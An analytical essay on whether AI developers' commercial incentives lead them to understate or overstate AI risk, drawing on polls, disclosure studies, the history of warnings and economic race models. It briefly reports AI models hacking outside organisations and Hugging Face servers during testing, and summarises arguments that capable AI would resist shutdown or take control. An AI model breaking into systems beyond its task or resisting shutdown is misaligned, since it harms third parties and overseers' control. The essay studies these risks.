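# Public trust in AI developers on safety, and whether commercial incentives lead them to downplay risk

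## What "downplaying risk" could mean and why it is hard to measure

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Frontier developers sell access to their models and also supply much of what outsiders know about how dangerous the models are. This is a conflict of interest, because they have a financial stake in how the risks are judged. Some critics suspect that it leads the companies to play down the dangers, while others accuse them of exaggerating the dangers.

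The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower AI development in September 2026 (ABC7 New York, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). At the end of that month, 74% of American adults said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The firms that know most about frontier models also profit from them, but neither that incentive nor the public's distrust shows whether their leaders understate the risk.

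The phrase "the risk" is also too vague, because it can refer to catastrophic or societal risk. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Societal risk means the chance of widespread harm short of that, such as job loss, misinformation or damage to mental health. A company can be frank about one and quiet about the other, and the linguist Emily Bender thinks AI companies do this. In remarks to the BBC quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she summed up their talk of danger to humanity as "look over here", a distraction from environmental destruction and exploited labour.

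Corporate documents show the opposite pattern. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) checked 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies against a list of 24 AI risks. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the top 100 companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination by AI systems, but only two acknowledged misalignment, which is AI acting against the goals of its designers or users. The sample includes only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders talk about catastrophe more than most. Bender and Saeri's team may both be right, about different companies and different kinds of statement.

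### Ways of saying too little

It helps to keep three quantities apart. Call *r* the size of a risk that the available evidence supports, *b* the size that people inside a company believe it to be, and *s* the size that the company's public statements convey. The company downplays the risk when *s* is smaller than *r*, and the shortfall has two parts:

*r* − *s* = (*r* − *b*) + (*b* − *s*)

The gap *b* − *s* reflects a company's candour and *r* − *b* reflects its judgement, so even a perfectly honest company can have a large *r* − *b*. The two gaps can cancel out if a company underestimates the risk and then exaggerates it for effect.

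When people accuse a company of downplaying risk, most mean that it says less than it believes. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk, as Fortune (2026) recounts. His departure shows that he felt constrained as an employee, but not that Google asked him to keep quiet. Internal messages, sworn testimony and comparisons of what people say before and after they leave would reveal this kind of downplaying.

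A company can also downplay a risk by leaving it out, without publishing anything false. The 11 general-purpose developers that did not acknowledge misalignment are an example. Finding such omissions means comparing a company's documents with a list of risks drawn up by someone else. Developers mostly work from their own lists. Their *safety frameworks* set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that the developer picks the risk categories, sets the thresholds and then judges its own safeguards sufficient. An outside list can reveal missing topics but not missing results. Finding those takes access to the company's files because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out, public information rarely lets an outsider tell "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

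Developers may also sincerely underestimate risk because of their position. One form of this is motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence, often without noticing, so that it favours the conclusion they want. Position can also narrow a person's view without such a motive. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) found that the AI agent developers it studied paid attention to risks close to their product's usefulness and deployment, and less to broad harms further downstream. It attributes this to the developers' individual judgement, earlier experience and the knowledge available in their organisations, and does not cite money as a cause. Leaked emails would not reveal sincere underestimation, because they would match the press releases. Measuring it would require experiments that randomly assign people a stake in the answer, or a comparison of insiders' forecasts with those of equally well-informed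 outsiders.

Selection could produce the same result without changing anyone's mind, if researchers who think the work might kill people turn the job down and untroubled ones take it. A contributor to the online discussion *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked* gave this as a reason for worried people to stay, guessing that researchers who build new capabilities would take safety more seriously if they ate lunch with someone worried than if they talked only to each other. To test for selection, one could look at what applicants, recruits and leavers believed before they joined or left. At some companies, that evidence might count against it. The State of AI reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. A company that employs people with such views in senior safety posts has not simply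 filtered out worried people.

### Rival accounts of the warnings

"Downplaying risk" could mean that companies understate the risk, and do so more as they stand to make more money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs. By August 2026 he was calling AI a multiplier of output, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had changed his message in a similar way. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, notes that both companies were then heading for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the public. The timing suggests a commercial motive, but it is also consistent with the two men having changed their minds after looking at the labour market.

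The opposite charge is that AI developers exaggerate risk, and its proponents offer several motives. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, argues that fear is a sales pitch, since a product that might end civilisation must be powerful. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a case that fits this account. OpenAI included a frightening story about GPT-4 in its system card, the document that describes a model's testing and failures, but left out the human prompts and interventions behind it. Leaving things out can therefore make a risk look larger as well as smaller. The other motives are political. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that tobacco companies met evidence of harm by calling for more research, whereas AI executives direct attention to speculative future threats, so that discrimination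 and deepfakes look small and only the makers of the technology seem fit to control it. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, adds regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain, and argues that executives scare lawmakers into passing regulation that the companies get to write.

In Kayser-Bril's version, exaggerating catastrophic risk serves to downplay societal risk. This argument is weakest on intent. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is unlikely and suggests that executives saw the story about catastrophic risk working and pushed ahead, but executives who believed the story could have done the same.

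David Krueger, an AI researcher, defended the companies' sincerity before Canadian parliamentarians. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he calls the idea that their warnings are a public-relations stunt "demonstrably false", because worries about extinction go back decades, to before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He allows that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product, but he thinks they are scared of what they are a few years from building and would like something to step in and defuse the race. This history shows that the companies did not invent the worry, but not that they report it accurately now. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) offers a different reason to take the companies at their word, since their staff work every week with models nobody else has seen, but outsiders cannot check their claims for the same reason.

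Finally, the catastrophic risk may be remote, which would leave developers little to downplay. Bode's less cynical explanation for some of the talk of doom is that engineers read a lot of science fiction and were frightened by their own "algorithmic card tricks". These engineers would be sincere but wrong, and even their milder warnings would overstate the risk. The charge of downplaying would then be credible only for societal risk.

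Someone who says AI companies understate the risk of catastrophe and someone who says that risk is remote could agree on everything the companies believe and say, and disagree only about *r*, the actual risk. Reporting on executives' motives will not settle that disagreement.

### Measuring without a true figure

Nobody knows the value of *r*. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so there is no frequency to compare anyone's statements with. Saeri and colleagues add that AI systems change too quickly for past incidents to predict future harm well. The Associated Press wrote, in a story carried by ABC7 New York, that "no one knows" how reasonable the fears of a cataclysm are. Insiders are not much more certain. In an interview quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg once put the probability of human extinction within a year of roughly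 human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

Waiting to see what happens would do little to show which risk estimate is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If the decade passes safely, the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. The ratio is 1.1, which is almost no evidence for either forecast. If extinction does happen, the evidence will come too late to be useful.

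Downplaying is easier to measure for societal risks, because some of the harm has already happened. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers report with the harms that news outlets have recorded. Bias and toxic content made up over 44% of the reported risks and 27% of the recorded harms. System failures and limitations made up 37% of the risks and 24% of the harms. Everything else made up less than a fifth of the risks but about half of the harms. Developers seem to focus on faults they can find by testing a model. News reports are also an imperfect measure, because they rarely cover slow, systemic harms.

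For catastrophic risk, researchers use substitutes such as expert judgement. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds, with 272 specialists in AI risk. The specialists thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" includes financial losses above $100 billion, a much lower threshold than mass death. The researchers then tested whether companies acknowledged the severe risks more often than the mild ones, and found no relationship (a rank correlation of −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.28). This is fair evidence of omission by large companies in general but poor evidence about *b* because, as the researchers say, a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it as a formality. People who specialise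 in AI risk are also likely to worry about it, so the selection problem recurs here in the opposite direction.

Comparing developers' private statements with their public ones tests candour directly. But the private statements come from lawsuits, leaks and former employees, so the record is incomplete, and the people who speak up are not a random sample of staff.

A third substitute is what companies say when they could be taken to court for misleading statements. A company must file an S-1 before it can sell shares to the American public, and Anthropic filed its own on October 26, 2026. The State of AI observes that until then, Anthropic had unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk. In the filing, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the filing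 unusually candid, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Without an agreed *r*, these verdicts can both be defensible, because Mills was comparing the filing with those of other companies and Mowshowitz was comparing it with his own view of the danger.

Liability also biases disclosure, because it gives lawyers a strong reason to list a risk and little reason to say how likely it is. The IPO expert Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Annual reports, too, often mention AI risk without specifics. In *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies listed in the UK, 41.2% of reports in 2025 mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% described a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named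 systems or measurable targets.

The remaining option is to look at what companies do. Economists call a statement or act a *costly signal* when an insincere party would lose a lot by making it. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* argues that companies give up nothing by publishing safety research and calling for international coordination, and that their real commitments lie in launching models and filing for IPOs. This is a good reason to discount warnings that require no sacrifice, but it doesn't show that the people giving them are insincere. If Krueger is right that executives doubt anything will stop the race, they might keep building while terrified. Conduct is more informative when a company gives up money for safety, since there are fewer innocent or cynical ways to explain it.

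### What people mean by trust

Surveys often combine at least three kinds of trust in AI companies: trust in their products, in their competence and in their motives. A programmer might trust Claude enough to use it every day, yet doubt that Anthropic can keep a much stronger model under control and suspect the company of withholding a bad test result to protect a launch. The Quinnipiac question about trust in the leaders of AI companies seems to be about motives, although a respondent who thinks those leaders are honest but not competent would also have answered "not so much".

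Amodei moved between these kinds of trust in an August 2026 post, which Ma reports. He said that ordinary people suspect companies of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", which is about motives. He then said that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered on their promises, and that what will work is "actually curing cancer". A cure would be strong evidence of a company's competence but little evidence of whether it was hiding a danger.

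Distrust of a company's motives does not show that it has been hiding anything, because candour can also produce distrust. Axios points out that when a company tells people its next models could be vastly more powerful, the obvious response is to ask why it is racing to build them. Amodei is betting that honesty about risk damages credibility no more than silence does, and may damage it less. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with deep access to company files verify safety claims, so that the public does not have to depend on anyone's character. Even people who strongly distrust the developers could then have some grounds for confidence.

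## Warnings from technologists before and after AI became a business

The original texts support Krueger's point that people worried about losing control of AI long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. They also show that the worry took quite different forms. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm society, traces the worry from fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920 to the first computer scientists.

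Alan Turing gave two talks on the subject in 1951, while he was at the University of Manchester. In the lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he argued that thinking machines would soon surpass people, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other, and he expected them to take control at some stage. In a BBC talk the same year, he considered controlling them by cutting the power "at strategic moments", and thought that humanity would feel humbled even if this worked. He did not explain what the machines would want or why their control would go badly for people.

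### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers machine

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, supplied much of what Turing had left out. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that people could lose control of a machine that was doing exactly what they had told it to.

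Wiener argued that a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how, so criticism comes too late to matter. An off switch doesn't help operators who don't know when to use it. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because their bodies don't tell them what position they are in.

Wiener wrote that a machine nobody can interrupt in time will carry its goal through to the end, so people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". He gave the example of a bottle factory set to maximise output, which bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles. Another example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear missiles. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring left out national survival, the machine might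 achieve a winning score in a war that destroyed the country.

Wiener's evidence that machines could outrun their makers was a checkers program written at IBM by Arthur Samuel. Programs of this kind rate a position by adding up weighted features of the board:

*V* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* measures a feature, such as the advantage in pieces or how freely the pieces can move, and each *w* sets how much that feature counts. A rigid program keeps the weights its author chose, while a learning program reviews its past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games it won. Wiener reported that such learning programs could clearly beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

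Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. Wiener had entirely rejected the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it. Samuel said the belief was correct. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them under the programmer's rules (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for *Fortune*, reported that Samuel also expected people to stay on top. Samuel argued that machines might one day rewrite their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how, which would take more understanding than the machines had.

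The weighted sum shows how both men could be describing the same kind of program. Samuel chose the features and the rule for adjusting the weights, but nobody chose the final weights. Modern neural networks learn the features as well. People still pick the training data and the objective, so in a thin sense everything in the machine still comes from them. But the engineers who train a language model cannot write down the rules by which it composes a paragraph, and did not need to know them to build it, so Samuel's claim that the teacher must understand more than the pupil no longer holds.

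Samuel was also too confident in dismissing neural networks. He guessed that building a reasonable copy of the brain's wiring was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Today's systems descend from the networks of artificial neurons that Burck's article was discussing, though they do not copy the brain. Burck estimated that duplicating the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, but his own figures (10 billion cells at 5 cents each, with about 100 connections per cell at 1 cent each) come to roughly $10 billion.

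Samuel's denial that machines have a will holds up better, but it does little to weaken Wiener's argument, because the bottle factory in Wiener's example has no will either. Wiener had invited the reply by writing about machine originality and comparing machines to clever slaves who dominate their masters. By 1964 he was clearly blaming people. If humans let machines become smarter than they are, he told U.S. News & World Report in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, "That will be suicide." The version of his argument that Samuel attacked has nevertheless lasted. The Associated Press story carried by ABC7 New York in September 2026 says Wiener warned that machines would pursue "their own objectives", but his main argument was about objectives that people had given them.

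The same story describes events that fit Wiener's argument. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Samuel could have called the break-ins subsidiary intentions, derived from the task the testers had set. But the testers had not foreseen that their instructions would lead to break-ins, and Wiener worried about such unforeseen results. Some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases, which supports Samuel's view that the fault lies with humans but doesn't make the machines safer.

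Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers, and readers in 1960 could reasonably have wondered whether that shaped his answer. According to Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, IBM's marketing staff worried around this time that "thinking machines" frightened customers, and the company began assuring customers that computers do only what people tell them to. Samuel's refutation closely resembled that sales message. In *Artificial Intelligence*, also written from IBM, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

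But IBM also profited when its machines looked clever. According to the biographical profile *Arthur Lee Samuel*, the company's president, Thomas J. Watson Sr., predicted that the first demonstration of the checkers program would raise IBM's share price by 15 points, and it did. IBM also allowed discussion of alarming ideas. In a 1959 IBM research lecture, the British statistician I. J. Good said that machines able to design better machines might bring either utopia or the extermination of the human race.

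Samuel's later writing is better evidence about his motives. He left IBM for Stanford in 1966. In comments he drafted there, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He may have been defending a position he had already taken in print, but he no longer had an IBM salary to protect. His employer would matter more if he had asked readers to trust him about something only IBM could check, but he made an argument about how programs work, and readers can see its weak step without knowing who paid him.

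### From Good to the 2015 open letter

Good turned his lecture's theme into a short argument in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument depends on an assumption that Good did not defend, that each improvement does not make the next so much harder that the process stalls. In a passage that Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Good added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

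Good also wrote in his 1965 paper that "the survival of man" depends on building such a machine early. AI companies have since given a similar reason for racing to build a technology they call dangerous. By 1998, Good himself suspected that "survival" should have read "extinction", according to James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*.

Joseph Weizenbaum, by contrast, warned mostly of societal risks that come from people's willingness to give up judgement. In the mid-1960s, as a computer scientist at MIT, he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to the lecture notes *Joseph Weizenbaum*, he was shocked when people wanted private conversations with it and therapists suggested using similar programs for treatment. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should not hand some tasks to computers even if computers could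 do them. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that he saw "no way to put a bound on" a computer's intelligence. But he thought that intelligence would stay alien to some human concerns because a computer would not grow up among people as a person does, and that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as objects. He also expected governments to use speech recognition to eavesdrop.

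McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, had answered partly by questioning Weizenbaum's motives. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy's review attributed the book to "new left" politics and to struggles over jobs at MIT. So a prominent researcher was attributing a warning to its author's self-interest long before there were AI companies to accuse of hype.

Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, when he published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* in April 2000. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that copy themselves, so that one mistake or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. These technologies might require only knowledge, not the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons need. He proposed giving up some lines of research altogether, which a technology executive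 would be unlikely to do as a sales pitch.

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the danger lay in an AI's indifference to people rather than resentment of them, because it might have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015), reviewing the book, describes how it moves from the ways people might build such a system to the dangers of the default outcome and strategies for avoiding them. Bostrom's central claim is that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. This explains why a machine might act against people, which Turing's lecture had not done, and it doesn't assume that machines have a will, which Samuel had denied.

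In August 2014 Elon Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, because it could redesign itself faster than people evolve. Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* that Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. This is direct evidence of a commercial reason for wanting less talk of risk, although Zuckerberg may also have thought the warnings were wrong, since in 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid.

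In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that thousands of people eventually signed, including Hawking, Musk, the founders of DeepMind, and other researchers from industry and academia. The signatories asked for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, but did not ask anyone to stop or slow down AI development.

### What the founders said before they had companies

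Several people who signed these letters later ran AI companies, and others already did. If they had made up the danger to sell a product, their warnings should have begun around when they had something to sell.

| Person | Early warning | Position at the time | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Doctoral thesis, 2008 | Student | DeepMind, 2010 |
| Dario Amodei | Discussion with MIRI, October 2013 | Academic scientist | Anthropic, 2021 |
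| Elon Musk | Public remarks, 2014 | Head of Tesla and SpaceX, former investor in DeepMind | OpenAI, 2015; xAI, 2023 |
| Sam Altman | Blog posts, early 2015 | President of Y Combinator, a start-up investor | OpenAI, 2015 |

Amodei has the clearest record of concern about AI safety before AI became a business. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 62-page document dated October 27, 2013, in which Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and others. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. Alexander also quotes a 2017 podcast interview in which Amodei worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. Amodei worked at OpenAI by then, but it was still a nonprofit with no product to sell.

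Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and called for governments to regulate it in a follow-up post. When he asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, critics suspected regulatory capture, but he had been asking for regulation since before OpenAI existed. His record is weaker evidence than Amodei's that the warnings came before the commercial interest, because his job in 2015 was investing in technology start-ups and OpenAI was founded less than a year after his first post. In June 2015 he joked that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Musk's record is weaker still, because he had invested in DeepMind before his best-known warnings.

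In May 2015 Altman told Musk in a private email that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had decided that it almost certainly could not. He thought it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email, which became public only through later litigation, suggests that Altman's private worry about AI was probably close to what he was saying in public at the time. It also shows him turning that worry into a reason to start an AI lab.

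Krueger's historical argument showed only that somebody had the worry first, but these dates show that some of the people now accused of inventing the danger were worried about it before they had anything to gain. Alexander concludes that the stories of a corporate plot are "clearly false", and I expect few readers of the 2013 document would disagree, at least about the claim that executives made up the danger.

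The dates of the warnings don't show that they are accurate, because a person can be sincerely wrong for a decade. They also don't rule out commercial use of the warnings. A founder who has always believed in the danger can still find that talking about it attracts recruits, investors and lawmakers' attention, and can choose when to mention it. In September 2024, when OpenAI was growing fast, Altman published an essay on the "Intelligence Age" that did not mention extinction.

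### The open statements of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and every later warning about AI came when there was already a large commercial market for it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. A few Google DeepMind researchers signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Altman replied that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. No leading lab paused. Musk had registered a new AI company about two weeks before the letter came out, so at least one signatory stood to gain if the leading labs paused.

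Other critics thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers. Timnit Gebru, who had left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a research paper, joined Emily Bender and two colleagues in making Bender's argument that the letter distracted from other harms, including the concentration of power.

Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the pause letter. He had worked for Google since 2013, and he told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he quit. He announced his departure on May 1, 2023, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. Alexander lists Hinton among the experts with no tie to a big company, which overlooks his decade at Google. But Hinton no longer had an employer to protect when he put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%.

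Later that month Hinton did sign a one-sentence statement published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed when it came out. They included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, dozens of employees of their three companies, Bill Gates, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

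The rest of the industry was mostly dismissive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Fear of extinction may be good for some businesses and bad for others, which would explain why the people earning the most from AI weren't spreading it. A young lab gains more than an established firm from seeming to have world-changing technology, and has less to lose from new rules.

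In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading developers did not sign, and their companies continued their work.

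Company leaders signed the statement that committed them to nothing definite, but not the two that would have stopped their work. A cynic would predict that pattern, and so would someone who thought that Altman and Amodei believed in the danger but considered a pause unenforceable or expected less careful rivals to take the lead. Their signatures are weak evidence of sincerity because signing required little of them, and their absence from the other two lists is weak evidence of insincerity because there were honest reasons to object. By September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, both men were calling for slower development.

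### Warnings that were wrong or came too early

People who compile lists of prescient warnings usually share the worry, and they tend to leave out failed predictions. Wiener made several. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he predicted "an abrupt and final cessation of the demand" for repetitive factory labour. Around the same time, he told a reporter that the new machines would need 10 or 20 years to become established. In 1964 he guessed that computers would store data in gene-like substances within a decade or so.

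Samuel's 1981 comments explain Wiener's mistake about factories well. Samuel wrote that people in the early 1950s did not appreciate how hard it is to connect a computer to the physical world, or how much even menial factory work depends on vision. Wiener had doubted that machines would soon translate languages or turn speech into writing without human help, but Samuel noted that computers had advanced furthest in handling information. Wiener was right that automation would spread, but wrong to expect it in factories before information work.

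Fear of mass unemployment peaked again in 1964 with *The Triple Revolution*, a statement on automation and jobs. According to *To get the whole world out of bed*, 34 prominent American intellectuals signed it, and more than 500 newspapers and magazines covered it within a year. Burck dismissed it, predicting that people would remember the computer for sustaining economic growth, and the following decades proved him right. Sceptics and enthusiasts of the period also made wrong predictions. Samuel thought that within about twenty years business people might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees, but it took closer to sixty. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

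More recent warnings have also included dates that passed without the predicted danger. In November 2014 Musk wrote, in an online comment that soon disappeared, that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the episode a publicity stunt, and it did bring OpenAI a great deal of attention. But a worried company would also have held the model back, and machine-written spam and propaganda did become common once later models wrote better.

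## How commercial incentives could bias risk assessments in either direction

Economic models can help distinguish sincere from commercial motives in episodes like the GPT-2 delay, because companies with different incentives do and say different things. Most of the relevant models date from the 1980s and concern salesmen, advisers and nuclear plants, so they apply to AI only where their assumptions hold.

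### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion, and its next model has some chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion, a little less than a year of global output. By spending $20 billion on a delay for safety work, the company could cut that chance by 0.1 percentage points. Society expects to save

0.001 × $100 trillion = $100 billion

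so the delay is worth five times what it costs. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its shareholders expect to save at most

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

and the company declines. The delay would have to cut the risk by 2 percentage points before it paid for itself, whereas society would want it for a cut of just over 0.02 points. The remaining $99 billion of expected harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides.

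Courts usually deal with externalities by making whoever causes harm pay for it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why this fails when the harm exceeds the firm's assets. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety. In his model, a firm chooses a level of care *x*, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident costing *L*. Society wants to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, but a risk-neutral firm with smaller assets *y* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. Each unit of risk reduction is therefore worth only *y*/*L* as much to the firm as to society, or one-hundredth as much if the loss is 100 times the firm's assets.

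A firm's incentive to be careful depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability a firm pays whenever it causes harm, but under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than due care. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% and a court would count the $20 billion delay as due care, a negligent company expects to lose $50 billion, so it chooses the delay instead. This works only if the court knows what due care would have been, and in AI the companies hold much of the evidence. Shavell also considers compulsory insurance, although no insurer could pay out $100 trillion. He finds that it leads firms to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe how careful they are, and no care if insurers can't.

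*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* describes an exception, since such firms take more care than they should under certain conditions. One possible reason is that victims can't claim money the firm has already spent on safety, so they in effect bear part of the cost. This effect is small in the AI example, where a 5% chance of catastrophe lowers the effective cost of the delay from $20 billion to $19 billion.

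The company in this example can understand the risk perfectly and still decline to reduce it. But it also has a reason to mislead. A regulator who knew the figures would order the delay, which would leave the company $19 billion worse off ($20 billion in costs, less the $1 billion it expects to save). The company would gain up to $19 billion by persuading the regulator that the delay achieves almost nothing, and its executives would find it convenient to believe this themselves.

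Extinction is the extreme case, because a company would lose no more money by causing it than by going bankrupt. Executives do have their own lives at stake, which Shavell's utility managers might not. That gives them a personal reason to be careful, but their deaths would be a very small part of the total harm.

### Racing with accurate beliefs

Competition can make a company take risks it would otherwise avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precaution *q* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus *q* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *q* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e*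 if a rival wins safely, where *e*, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much the team minds losing.

When no team knows how capable anyone is, a team that trims its precautions by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *qe*, so the team gains *εqe*/*μ*. The cost is that in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by *ε*, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the two balance:

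*q* = *μ* / (*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *μ* set to 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity both raise the danger here, although extra teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high. More surprisingly, knowing about capabilities also raises the danger, because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to stay in the race, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same. This is an argument against publishing safety tests only if rivals can also learn from them how strong a model is.

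The model is too simple for its percentages to serve as forecasts. It has a single winner, a single chance of disaster, no regulator and no agreement between the teams. AI companies have sold competing systems for years, and they can learn from small failures between releases. The model also assumes that precaution only slows a team down, although a safer product may sell better.

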